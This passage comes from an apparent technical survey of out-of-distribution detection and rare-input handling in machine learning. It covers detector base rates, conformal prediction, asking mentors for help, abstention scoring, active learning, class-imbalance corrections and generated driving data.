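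The AUC doesn't show this problem because it compares one ordinary input with one OOD input, as if the two were equally common. The share of alarms that are true depends on how common OOD inputs are. If one input in 50 were OOD, 28% of the same detector's alarms would be true.

### Rare valid inputs and small training sets

A small training set makes detection harder because it leaves out more of the ordinary inputs. A detector may then be unable to tell an out-of-distribution input from a rare but valid one, such as an unusual school bus.

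A simple model shows the size of the effect. Suppose a detector can tell only whether an input's kind appeared in training, and it may flag at most 5% of ordinary inputs. If 37% of ordinary inputs are of unseen kinds, it can flag only 5/37 of the inputs that look new. OOD inputs look the same to it as these ordinary ones, so it catches only about 14% of them. The table applies this calculation to the Zipf distribution with 50,000 kinds.

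| Training examples | Ordinary inputs of unseen kinds | OOD inputs caught |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 57% | 9% |
| 5,000 | 37% | 14% |
| 50,000 | 17% | 29% |
| 500,000 | 2.4% | 100% |

A real detector can do better than the modelled one if it generalises, for example by recognising that an unfamiliar bus resembles other buses. It can also do worse, because it may mistake an OOD input for a known kind, which the modelled detector never does.

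Small samples cause statistical problems too. ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, so their covariance matrix contains about 2.1 million separate numbers to estimate. With fewer examples than features, the matrix has no inverse, so developers have to adjust it before calculating a Mahalanobis distance. The threshold is also unreliable if it comes from few examples. With 200 held-out images, the lowest 5% of scores belong to only ten images.

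A larger training set helps a detector distinguish valid kinds of input from out-of-distribution (OOD) ones, but it can remove the disagreement that ensembles and related methods rely on. Li and colleagues trained the last layer of a classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks in a way that represents uncertainty about its parameters. As they added training data, this uncertainty shrank and OOD detection got worse, approaching the performance of a single model. With more ordinary examples, the possible models agree on how to separate the known classes, and they come to agree about OOD inputs as well.

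### Monitoring a stream of inputs

A detector that judges one input at a time can miss a shift that makes a familiar kind of input more common. If the training set contains school buses, each bus on a school route resembles the training data, even when buses have become two hundred times as common. To notice the change, developers have to compare groups of inputs.

A two-sample test compares a batch of recent inputs with a sample of the training data. It measures a difference between them, such as the gap between their average scores, and calculates how often chance would produce a difference that large if both came from the same distribution.

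The detector's alarms can serve this purpose even if most are false. The same detector flags about 5% of inputs when OOD inputs are very rare, and 6.8% when one input in 50 is OOD. In a batch of 10,000 inputs, alarms would rise from about 500 to about 680. This shift would be obvious, because chance typically moves the count by only about 22. The sepsis model's alert rate gave this kind of signal when it more than doubled in the weeks around the first COVID-19 cases.

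But a batch test is nearly useless for isolated events. One OOD input in 10,000 raises the alarm rate by only 0.009 percentage points, and developers would need over 20 million inputs to distinguish that increase from chance. The test also doesn't identify which input is OOD, so it can't stop a car from acting on it.

The cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, which dates from 1954, looks for small changes that persist. It keeps a running total:

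g_t = max(0, g_(t−1) + e_t − ν − k),

where e_t is the latest measurement, ν its usual average and k an allowance for ordinary variation. Suppose a daily alarm rate usually averages 5%, the allowance is 0.5 points and the method signals a shift when the total passes 5. If the rate rises to 6.8% and stays there, the total grows by 1.3 a day and passes 5 on the fourth day. If the rate rises for one day only, the total returns to zero within three days. The method therefore suits sustained shifts better than brief ones.

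Pal and colleagues point out that a shift test can correctly show no shift while many rare kinds of input still lack training examples. Shift tests also need a sample of inputs from actual use, so developers can't use them to detect shift before release.

### Language models

Since outsiders can rarely check a large language model's training data, OOD detection is easier to test on a model trained for one clear task. Li and colleagues used BART, an older language model, trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The model was right on 96.3% of ordinary examples. On two other collections of sentence pairs, scores based on its uncertainty missed more than 95% of the pairs in one and more than 92% in the other, about as many as random flagging would miss.

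For newer models, researchers often ask instead whether the model's probabilities predict its mistakes. Plaut describes tests of 15 language models on five sets of multiple-choice questions. The probability a model gave its chosen answer helped predict whether that answer was correct, especially in more capable models. This was true even of chat models, whose probabilities are poorly calibrated. For example, a model that gives its right answers a probability of 0.9 and its wrong ones 0.8 is badly calibrated if it is often wrong, but a threshold of 0.85 would perfectly separate the right answers from the wrong ones.

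These results are encouraging for short questions with one correct answer. They are weaker evidence about long tasks, where a model takes many steps and an early mistake can affect everything that follows.

### Agents and the moved coin

An agent's actions affect what it observes next, which creates shifts that a detector for single images can't detect. Mittag and colleagues tested eight detectors on an agent that controls a simulated lunar lander. Several reliably detected corrupted observations and abrupt changes in conditions. Delayed observations and changes in the effects of actions were much harder to detect. A delayed reading looks valid because only its timing is wrong. To address this, one detector predicts the next state from the current state and action, then measures the error. The tests covered only one agent in one simple environment, so the ranking of detectors may not hold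 for other agents or environments.

In CoinRun, a subtler test, the agent of Langosco and colleagues kept running to the end of the level after the coin had moved. Plaut describes newer experiments in which such an agent could ask for help, and an expert then took over for the rest of the level. The experiments compared methods that asked equally often. An ensemble did no better than asking at random at the start of a level, and neither did SVDD, which learns a compact region around ordinary inputs and measures how far outside it a new one falls. A threshold on the probability of the agent's preferred action did better than random asking, though Plaut describes all the methods as moderately successful at best.

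This result doesn't show that the probability threshold detected the moved coin. The experiment measured the agent's reward, and the other of the two best methods ignored the agent's observations. It asked for help with a fixed probability at every step, so agents that took longer were more likely to get help. An agent that has missed the coin and is stuck at the wall takes a long time. Plaut notes that this approach works only because going to the wall does no harm in CoinRun.

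The earlier paper *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) supports this caution. It found that agents did worse when they used a probability threshold to decide when to ask for help than when they asked at random. Agents using the threshold mostly asked at the far wall, after they had missed the coin, and rarely when they came across it. However, the two studies used different random baselines. In the earlier study, the random method asked with a fixed probability at every step, like the successful method in the newer experiments, and the expert chose only one action before returning control.

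Trinh and colleagues then trained two more systems to decide when to ask for help, this time on levels where the coin had been moved. The first received the game image and asked for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't, so the image contained enough information to detect the coin. The second received only the agent's internal features. It asked less often when the coin was visible (6.1%) than when it wasn't (13.4%), and mostly asked near ledges, where coins often lay.

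The agent had apparently never learned to represent the coin, because running to the wall had always earned the reward. A detector that relies on such an agent's features has the same problem as the one that couldn't tell dogs from cats. A detector that uses the raw image avoids this, but the coin takes up very few pixels, and without examples of moved coins, nothing in the detector's training makes it give the coin's position more weight than a change in the background.

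## Abstaining, asking for help and falling back

Detecting an unfamiliar input prevents harm only if the system then does something safer than it otherwise would have. It can abstain, either by declining to answer or act or by handing the decision to someone else. It can also switch to a fallback, a simpler behaviour that its developers consider safe, as when a self-driving car pulls over. Both responses have drawbacks, including when a false alarm triggers them.

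### Answering only the easier inputs

In selective prediction, a model answers only when its confidence is above a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers the error rate on the inputs the model answers, but leaves more inputs for someone else to handle. For example, a program that reads scans might pass the ones it is least sure about to doctors.

| Scans the program answers | Errors among them | Error rate | Scans left for doctors |
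|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 75 | 7.5% | 0 |
| 950 | 50 | 5.3% | 50 |
| 800 | 20 | 2.5% | 200 |
| 500 | 5 | 1.0% | 500 |

The first 50 referrals remove one program error for every two scans referred, but the last 300 remove only one for every twenty. If a wrong answer is c times as bad as a referral, and the program's confidence is accurate, it should refer every scan on which its confidence is below 1 − 1/c. For c = 20, the threshold is 95%.

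Selective prediction removes the errors the model is unsure about, so confident errors remain. Suppose ten of the 1,000 scans show a rare cancer that was absent from the training set. The program misreads all ten, and is confident enough about four of them to keep them among its 500 answers. Its overall error rate is still 1%, but four of its five errors are missed cancers, and its error rate on the rare-cancer scans it answers is 100%.

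### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, replaces a single answer with a list of possible ones. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes a simple version for a classifier.

1. Set aside n labelled examples that the model did not train on, such as 500. These are the calibration set.
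2. Give each example a score of 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the correct label. A high score means that the model was badly wrong.
3. Choose an acceptable error rate α. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For n = 500 and α = 10%, this is the 451st score. Call it q.
4. For each new input, list every label with a probability of at least 1 − q.

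If q is 0.85, the list includes every label with a probability of at least 15%. For an image that the model rates as 60% car, 25% van and 10% billboard, the list is "car, van".

If the new input comes from the same distribution as the calibration set, the list contains the correct label with a probability of at least 1 − α, however bad the model is. This is because the input's score is equally likely to take any of the 501 positions in the combined ranking, so the chance that it is among the lowest 451 is 451/501, just over 90%. But a bad model produces long lists. A system could act when the list has one label and ask for help when it has more. However, the guarantee applies to all the lists together, so those with one label could be wrong more than 10% of the time.

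The guarantee can also hold while the method fails completely on a rare kind of input. If that kind makes up 1% of inputs, the lists could omit the correct label for all of them and still reach 90% overall by including it for 91% of the rest. Angelopoulos and Bates note that the simple version tends to fall short of the target on hard groups and exceed it on easy ones. *Conformal Prediction with Macro-Coverage Guarantees* (2026) describes the same pattern across classes, with rare ones below the target and common ones above it.

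Calculating a separate q for each class would help, but rare classes have too few calibration examples for it. For a 90% guarantee, a class needs at least nine. With eight, step 3 needs the ninth score, which doesn't exist, so the method has to put that class on every list. Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, found that on two image collections of 1,081 and 8,142 classes, existing methods gave either short lists that too often left out the right answer for some classes or extremely long lists. If 5,000 of the 8,142 classes had fewer than nine calibration examples, calculating q separately would put at least 5,000 names on every list.

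Ding and colleagues propose a compromise that sets each class's threshold between a value calculated for that class alone and the value shared by all classes. They also propose a score designed to raise the average success rate across classes, with every class counting equally. This gives rare classes more weight, but with 1,000 classes, total failure on ten of them still lowers the average by only one percentage point. If an object belongs to none of the model's classes, no threshold can put the right name on the list.

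### Reweighting after a shift

The guarantee no longer holds if the distribution changes after calibration. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) measured the effect on 1,503 records of noise from aircraft wing sections. The method predicted ranges meant to contain the true noise level 90% of the time. Over 5,000 random splits of the data, they did so 90.2% of the time without shift. This fell to 82.2% when the researchers resampled the test data to favour certain conditions.

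They fixed this by weighting each calibration example by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. q is then the score below which 90% of the total weight lies. The total includes the new input's own weight, with its score treated as infinitely high. The success rate returned to 90.8% with the true weights and was 91.0% with weights estimated from unlabelled test inputs.

Reweighting makes the calibration set effectively smaller, because a few examples count for much more than the rest. A common estimate of the effective size is (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the weight of each example. In the school-bus example, where bus scenes become two hundred times as common, each bus scene has a weight of 200 and every other scene has a weight of 0.98. A calibration set of 10,000 scenes with one bus scene then has an effective size of about 2,000.

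If the 10,000 calibration scenes include no bus, reweighting has no bus scores to give more weight to. When the system encounters a bus, the new scene's weight is only 2% of the total, which hardly changes q, so the system treats the scene almost like any other. With 500 calibration scenes and no bus, the new scene's weight would be 29% of the total. Since this is more than 10%, q becomes infinite and the method lists every possible answer, which is safe but amounts to saying "I don't know".

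The theorem excludes kinds of input that the calibration source could never produce, because their weight would be infinite. One technique Tibshirani and colleagues used to estimate weights gave infinite values about 2% of the time, so they capped those values. The cap was reasonable in their experiment because the shifted data came from the original records. In real use, a cap would hide infinite weights, which might be the only sign that an input is new.

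Developers also have to know which shift to correct for. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) relaxes this requirement by protecting against a family of shifts chosen in advance. The method still relies on the same calibration examples, which provide no evidence about kinds of input they don't include.

### Asking a mentor

An agent can't learn to avoid an irreparable mistake by trial and error, because it can't recover from the first one. If it faces two untried actions, one disastrous and one excellent, it can't tell which is which. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) therefore lets the agent ask a mentor, who shows it what to do in the current situation.

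Plaut and colleagues multiply the probabilities of avoiding catastrophe on each decision to get the overall chance of avoiding it. This measure is demanding because an agent that is 99.9% safe on each decision has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 of them. The agent's regret is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. The researchers want both the regret and the share of decisions on which the agent asks for help to approach zero as the number of decisions T grows.

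Their main assumption is local generalisation, which means that advice for one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. If μ(x, a) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action a in situation x, and m(x) is the mentor's action there, then for any other situation x′

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′),

where L is a constant.

Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an agent that asks a mentor for help on a share of decisions that shrinks toward zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. Their proof divides the possible situations into many small sections. In each section, either of two actions could be the safe one, and advice about one section gives no information about the others.

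With 10,000 sections, a million decisions, 1,000 questions and L = 1, the agent gets advice in at most a tenth of the sections and has to guess in the rest, so it is wrong about 450,000 times. Each wrong guess has an average chance of one in 40,000 of causing a catastrophe, but together they leave the agent about one chance in 77,000 of avoiding one.

The result changes if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough to learn, meaning that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of limited complexity. For some classes, the situations must also not be too concentrated on a few points. The agent then follows two rules.

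1. Use a standard learning algorithm to propose an action, and check with the mentor at random from time to time.
2. Before acting, look for a similar earlier situation in which the mentor chose the proposed action. If there is none, ask.

The learning algorithm makes few mistakes, and asking for help in unfamiliar situations limits the harm from each one. Under these assumptions, both the regret and the share of decisions on which the algorithm asks for help approach zero.

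In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extended the result to agents whose actions affect which situations they meet later. Such an agent eventually earns almost as much reward per step as its mentor. But if n numbers describe each situation, the bound on the number of questions it asks over T steps grows roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), which Plaut and colleagues call "only barely sublinear" for large n. To halve the guaranteed upper limit on the share of steps where it asks a question, the agent has to run 2^(2n+2) times as long, which is 16 times for n = 1 and about four million times for n = 10.

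The agent in this theory starts with no data, and the paper suggests that an initial training set could greatly reduce the number of questions. As a rough illustration, an agent in the Zipf example that asked about every unseen kind of input would ask about 17% of inputs after 50,000 training examples and 2.4% after 500,000. Asking for help is therefore more burdensome when the training set is small, which is also when the agent most needs help.

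The paper also acknowledges that its algorithm has to measure similarity perfectly, which is like having a perfect detector of out-of-distribution inputs. No such detector exists. The theory shows that caution and competence are compatible in principle, but it guarantees nothing about any current system.

### Giving credit for "I don't know"

A language model can also abstain, which lets it avoid the lower bound on hallucination. But most tests discourage this. If a correct answer scores one point and anything else scores zero, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks in 2025. Nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the tenth gave partial credit.

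They propose that each question state a confidence target t. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. For a model with a probability p of being right, the expected score of answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. The penalty is one point at t = 0.5, three at t = 0.75 and nine at t = 0.9. (The paper prints two for t = 0.75, but its formula gives three.)

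Suppose two models can each reliably answer 70 of 100 questions. On the other 30, the first responds "I don't know" and the second guesses, getting six right. Ordinary scoring gives the first model 70 points and the second 76. At t = 0.75, each error loses three points, so the second model loses 72 points for its 24 errors and scores 4, while the first still scores 70.

Some school examinations already penalise wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues add that the instructions should state the confidence target, because if the penalty is hidden, its size determines whether a cautious or a bold model scores best. They also want the rule added to established tests, such as those for fixing software, because a separate hallucination test would have little influence while many other tests reward guessing. Giving models a search tool doesn't solve the problem, since guessing still scores better than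 abstaining when the search fails.

This scoring rewards a model for abstaining when it is likely to be wrong, but only on the questions in the test. A model that is 95% confident about an unfamiliar input will still answer at t = 0.9. The penalty also doesn't reflect how much harm a wrong answer would do, and Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical to match penalties to the harm in each application.

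### Fallbacks without a helper

An agent needs a fallback if nobody is available to help. Plaut summarises a theory in which the agent chooses between its trained behaviour and a fallback that always earns zero reward. The agent uses its trained behaviour only in situations fairly similar to those it was trained on, but it can try it in less familiar ones if it will be in use for longer. If rewards change gradually and situations are independent of one another, the agent's average reward approaches the best possible. However, an agent that falls back never finds out what would have happened if it had used its trained behaviour.

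Plaut also describes an experiment with 12 language models on 144 simulated tasks involving software tools. The researchers told the models to quit whenever they couldn't rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely. With this instruction, the average safety score rose by 0.40 and the average helpfulness score fell by 0.03, both on scales from 0 to 3. Merely mentioning that the models could quit raised the average safety score by 0.17. A language model assigned the scores, and the experiment didn't test whether a general reminder to be safe would have worked as well.

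Quitting a software task usually leaves things as they were, although a half-finished change to a database may be worse than none. On a freeway, a stopped car is a hazard. Suppose stopping in a lane has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a serious crash, and driving past a truly unfamiliar object has a one in 100 chance. Stopping at every alarm is then safer than ignoring them all only if more than 1% of alarms are true. If one alarm in 527 is true, as in the earlier example of a good detector with very rare unfamiliar inputs, stopping at every alarm causes about five times as many serious crashes.

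Pulling onto the shoulder is safer than stopping in a lane, but the car has to find the shoulder and judge the traffic. Smoke or floodwater that triggered the alarm may also impair those abilities. Developers therefore have to test a fallback in the unusual conditions where the car will need it, and they have few examples of those conditions.

### Slow or mistaken helpers

A car travelling at 65 miles per hour covers about 290 metres in the ten seconds a remote operator might take to answer. Plaut therefore recommends that agents also act cautiously while they wait for help.

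Waiting times can be much longer when many systems ask for help at once. Twenty operators who each need two minutes per request can answer ten requests a minute. In the hypothetical robotaxi fleet, they could handle 4,000 alarms spread over a day. But if a storm floods several roads and 1,000 cars ask together, the last one waits 100 minutes for an answer.

The helper may also lack the knowledge the system needs. In the theory of Plaut and colleagues, the agent becomes nearly as safe as its mentor, which doesn't help if the mentor is unsafe in the same situations. The Waymo car that stopped for a school bus in January 2026 requested help and got the wrong answer. In the skin-cancer study, dermatologists also did worse on the uncommon diseases that were difficult for the programs.

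Referred cases tend to be hard, so a helper's average error rate can be misleading. In the scan example, the program makes 20 errors on the 800 scans it answers and would have made 55 on the 200 it refers. If doctors misread 10% of the referred scans, the total falls from 75 errors to 40. If they misread 30%, it rises to 80. A hospital should therefore measure its doctors' accuracy on referred scans before relying on them as a safeguard.

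### Limiting where a system operates

An operator can avoid some of these problems by keeping the system out of conditions it handles badly. Engineers call the permitted conditions the operational design domain. It may exclude certain roads, weather or times of day, as when Waymo took its cars off freeways.

Such limits are often easier to enforce than a detector's threshold. A map shows whether a route includes a freeway, so the car doesn't have to recognise a strange arrangement of cones at full speed. The decision also comes before the trip, when refusing is safe and causes little disruption. But the limits have to be broad. If one freeway trip in 1,000 involves a closed lane, the operator gives up 1,000 trips to avoid one dangerous encounter.

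Limits also work only for conditions the operator can foresee. A road may flood halfway through a trip, and school buses run on the ordinary streets where a robotaxi has to drive. A car that stays off freeways collects no new examples of freeway closures, so its developers have to get them some other way before they can lift the restriction.

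## Collecting and generating rare examples

An event that occurs in one driving scene in a million will appear about ten times in ten million random scenes, but a developer who knows what the event is may be able to stage it ten times in an afternoon. Staging raises the event's share of the data, which collecting more random scenes would not do. The staged scenes still need variety, as the household robots' demonstrations did. Many dangerous events are too risky to stage, so developers search old recordings for rare examples, give extra weight to the few they have, or generate new ones.

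### Searching existing recordings

A company with a large fleet probably has recordings of many rare events, but nobody has time to watch everything. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo searched 6,391,012 miles of driving. Software had already labelled the objects and movements in the recordings. The researchers applied rules for categories such as construction zones, special vehicles and debris, with help from AI models that handle both images and text. This left 6,888 miles, and human reviewers kept about 30% of what they checked, or 0.03% of the original total. Finding one such mile would take about 3,100 miles of viewing at random, compared with just over three after the search.

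A search like this finds only events that the rules describe and the labelling software recognises. If the software labels an overturned lorry as a wall, a rule about lorries won't find it.

Other searches rely less on a list of hazards. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) gives each element of a scene a rarity score of

log((N + α)/(n + α)),

where N is the number of images, n is the number that contain the element, and α is a small constant that prevents division by zero. In 100,000 images, an element that appears in ten of them scores about 9, and one that appears in half of them scores 0.7. An image's score is the sum for its elements, adjusted so that crowded scenes don't win just by containing more objects. But this sum can miss rare combinations. A police officer and a green light are both ordinary, while an officer holding back traffic at a green light is not.

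In *nuReasoning* (2026), an AI model rates 30-second clips from 1 to 10, and a rare object counts only if it makes the car react, for example by braking. This removes clips in which the rare object is harmless, but it could also remove a clip in which the car should have braked and didn't, unless the model's separate safety assessment flags it.

### Active learning

In active learning, developers train a model on a small labelled set, use it to select examples from an unlabelled pool, pay people to label those, and train the model again. They commonly select the examples the model is least certain about.

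In *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, Silcock and Löwe (2026) tested the method on text where about 1% of documents belonged to the target class. At that rate, labelling 1,000 random documents yields about ten examples of the class. Each run started with 100 labelled documents, half of them from the rare class, and added 1,000 more over ten rounds. On news articles, selecting the documents the model was least certain about raised the F1 score from 0.52 to 0.69. F1 combines the share of flagged documents that are correct with the share of the class found.

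Uncertainty-based selection did much worse than random selection, however, when the starting examples covered only part of a harder class. The task was to find hate speech against religious groups, and all the starting examples of hate speech were about Muslims. With uncertainty-based selection, the final classifier found only 2% of the test comments that attacked other religions, compared with 17% with random selection. The classifier had classified such comments as not hate speech with high confidence, so the method rarely selected them for labelling.

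Discriminative active learning avoids this by training a second model to tell labelled documents from unlabelled ones, then selecting the unlabelled documents least like the labelled set. It found 55% of the comments about other religions, so it can find kinds of input that nobody has named, as long as they are in the pool. However, the test had only 63 comments about other religions, and with every method, more than four in five of the comments that the classifier flagged were false alarms. On the news articles, almost every active learning method found the omitted topic, so the danger depends on the task. Developers usually can't tell whether their own task has this problem, because they don't have labels for the kinds of input they missed.

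*Active Learning under Simulated Class Imbalance and Label Shift* (Combes, Coeurjolly and Derville, 2026) found that active learning usually beat random selection in simulations of very rare industrial defects. Active learning became less efficient under strong label shift, which can arise when a factory can store only some of its images.

### Reweighting and oversampling

Developers can also give the rare examples they already have more influence by reweighting them, repeating them (oversampling) or discarding common examples (undersampling). A method called SMOTE creates new rare examples between existing ones. Given a patient aged 40 with a 30 mm tumour and another aged 50 with a 50 mm tumour, it might create one aged 45 with a 40 mm tumour.

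None of these methods helps with a kind that has no examples at all. They also make a rare event look more common than it is. Suppose a share π of real cases are positive and developers balance the training set so that half are. The odds that a well-fitted model gives to a positive case are then too high by a factor of

(1 − π)/π.

If 1% of patients have a disease but a model is trained on a set where half do, its predicted odds of disease are 99 times too high, and a patient whose real risk is 10% gets a predicted risk of 92%.

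van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, observed this effect in models that predict whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. About 19% of the training cases were, so the formula gives a factor of 4.2. Balancing the data inflated the odds by a factor of 3.7 to 4.5, depending on the method, and the models ranked patients no better than before. It did raise the share of cancers caught at a 50% threshold from about 30% to around 70%, but lowering the threshold to 19% on the original model had much the same effect. Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, repeated the comparison on ten clinical data sets with over 600,000 patients. Balancing again brought no general improvement in ranking and made the predicted probabilities less accurate.

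Inflated probabilities can do harm when people act on them. The review *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* describes a suicide model whose developers gave each death 124 times the weight of each survival. With that weighting, a person with a real risk of one in 125 would get a predicted risk of 50% unless someone corrected it.

Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, found a smaller problem in models built from decision trees. The average gap between predicted and actual frequencies rose from 0.052 to 0.061 with SMOTE, but to 0.186 with undersampling. In a data set with 34 positive cases, undersampling left about 50 training examples, and the gap rose from 0.008 to 0.395. Adjusting the SMOTE models' probabilities on held-out data reduced their average gap to 0.021, lower than without balancing. Andersen and colleagues cite simulations in which such adjustments did not fully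 repair the damage, so developers should check the result on data with the real proportions.

These studies mostly used tabular data and fairly simple models. Balance can matter more for a neural network that would otherwise learn a shortcut, as in the example of birds and their backgrounds. But giving rare classes extra weight doesn't guarantee that a network will learn them well. Rangwani (2024), in *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data*, reports that training can settle at a saddle point, where the loss on rare classes is locally flat but could still fall further. A training method designed to escape such points significantly improved the results.

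### Training for the worst-served group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so it can accept terrible results for a small group. Group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO) instead looks for the model f whose worst group does best:

min over f of max over g of L_g(f),

where L_g(f) is the model's average loss on group g. As *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) explains, this is the same as preparing for the worst possible mixture of the groups. No mixture can have a higher average loss than its worst group, so the worst mixture consists of that group alone. The method therefore guards against any shift that only changes how common the listed groups are.

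The table shows invented losses for two models.

| | Group A (98% of data) | Group B (1%) | Group C (1%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.05 | 2.00 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Model 2 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 2.50 | 0.13 |

Ordinary training selects Model 1. If developers list only groups A and B, Group DRO selects Model 2, because its worst loss on those groups is 0.40, compared with 2.00 for Model 1. The loss on group B falls, but the loss on group C rises from 0.20 to 2.50. If the developers had also listed group C, Group DRO would have selected Model 1.

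Group DRO can greatly improve accuracy on listed groups. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) reports that it raised accuracy on the worst-served group from 8% to 56% in an income-prediction task where one group made up about 1% of the data.

*Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of the problem with group C. Any division of the population into groups includes at least one group whose omission has one of two results. Either ordinary training was already optimal for the remaining groups, so Group DRO need not improve on it, or some model that is optimal for the remaining groups does worse on the omitted group than an ordinarily trained model. The proof doesn't imply that every omission does harm, but developers can easily omit a group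 that matters because it may not exist yet. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, the medically important groups changed as new variants emerged and people were vaccinated.

Gourabathina and colleagues propose a method that needs no list of groups. It finds the features shared by examples where the model gives the correct label a low probability, then corrects the model's output along those features only. On intensive-care records, the method raised accuracy on the worst-served group by 6.1 percentage points over ordinary training. It still needs labelled examples of the cases the model gets wrong.

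Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, found that validation data with too few minority examples was unreliable for choosing between models. With five such examples, one extra mistake lowers the measured accuracy on that group by 20 percentage points.

A correction can also fail on cases similar to those it was designed for. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tested methods after changing the make-up of the minority group, for example by changing the mix of species in a group of birds. Most existing methods lost accuracy on the worst-served group. One of them, PDE, had done slightly better than the paper's method on the original data, but its accuracy fell by about 34.7% after the change.

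### Altered and generated examples

Augmentation adds altered copies of real examples, such as mirrored or darkened photographs. It works when developers know how a change affects the correct output. For example, mirroring a photograph of a school bus doesn't change the correct label, but mirroring a "no left turn" sign changes it to "no right turn". Of the corrections Delzer and Bender compared, the most consistent adds counterfactual images, which are real images changed just enough to reverse the model's decision. Training on these images teaches the model which features to stop relying on.

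Newer methods use image and video generators. *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* (2025) generated seven variants of each real driving clip. Adding some of these variants improved lane detection at every amount of real data tested. The gain was largest, at 6.0%, with only 2,000 real clips.

Adding generated images does not always help. *Synthetic Augmentation for Data-Scarce Object Detection* (Félix, Dehban and Ventura, 2026) started with 200 real images from each of six collections and added 50 to 200 copies in which a generator had redrawn some of the objects. On real test images, detection improved in four collections and got worse in two. The score for brain scans rose from 21.4 to 31.6 out of 100, while the score for road traffic fell from 44.8 to 42.0. Standard measures of image quality did not reliably predict which images would help. In the validation tests, choosing objects at random gave a slightly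 larger average gain than targeting the under-represented types. The researchers repeated each training run only three times, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

Simulation can also create whole scenes that no car has recorded. Waymo (2026) describes a generator built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. Engineers can describe a scene in words, rearrange the road and the other vehicles, or change how the Waymo car drives. The generator then produces matching camera images and lidar data (distance measurements made with lasers). Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant, a pedestrian dressed as a T. rex and a flooded street with floating furniture.

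Waymo gives no measurement of how much these simulated scenes improve its cars' driving. Two months after it published the simulated flooded street, one of its cars slowed down for a real flooded road and then drove on. A company's ability to simulate a hazard is not evidence that its cars can handle it, though simulated floods may still be useful.

Some studies do measure the gain. *M4World* (2026) presents another driving-scene generator and tests it on trucks hauling large trees, whose branches hide almost the whole truck from behind. Hundreds of thousands of hours of driving had yielded fewer than five clips of such trucks. After being adapted to those clips, the generator produced 500 new ones. A detector trained on 50,000 ordinary clips found 1% of the tree trucks in a test with 99 labelled examples. With the generated clips added to its training data, it found 69.7%, and its performance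 on ordinary driving stayed the same. This is strong support for targeted data, since the additions made up only 1% of the training set. But real footage of these trucks is so scarce that 99 examples from it may show only a few different vehicles. Testing the detector on trucks hidden under hay or scaffolding would help show whether it learned about more than trees.

Gains are smaller for objects that a model already detects fairly well. *SynthDrive* (2025) reports that adding simulated examples to nuScenes, a real driving dataset, improved motorcycle detection by 4.0%. In *OpenLongTail* (2026), generated camera views raised a driving model's average score on 53 rare events from 0.534 to 0.748, nearly the 0.764 it reached with real views. The model had no collisions, but the test was a simulation. Even if the simulation were perfectly realistic, 53 events without a collision would be compatible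 with a true collision rate of over 5%.

A generator can also fail to produce cases that are rare in its training data. Rangwani found that image generators trained on long-tailed data often leave out rare classes or produce very little variety within them. Waymo uses a generator trained on much more than driving video, which is a sensible response to this problem. The survey *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) adds that a generator instructed to make scenes dangerous may produce physically impossible ones, and that the field lacks a standard way to measure how fully generated data covers the long tail.

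### Learning from incidents

Most of these methods work only after someone has identified the kind of example that is needed. *Cosmos 3* (2026), for instance, organises its simulated driving data around predefined families of scenes, such as emergency vehicles, sudden lane changes and unusual pedestrian movements. An engineer can ask for an elephant only if someone on the team has thought of one. Random collection and some forms of active learning can find kinds that nobody anticipated, but only if those kinds occur in the data and someone recognises their importance.

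Dietterich (2025), in *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems*, recommends dividing a system's permitted operating conditions into scenarios and collecting data for each. He notes that general-purpose AI has no defined set of operating conditions, except in narrow applications. To find unidentified hazards, he suggests counting anomalies and near misses, which can reveal a new kind of failure before it causes harm.

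Some near misses are hard to notice. In Dietterich's example, a car is supposed to stay two metres from pedestrians. A pedestrian sees it coming and jumps out of the way, so the gap never falls below two metres and the car records no problem. To detect the near miss, the system has to work out what would have happened if the pedestrian had not moved.

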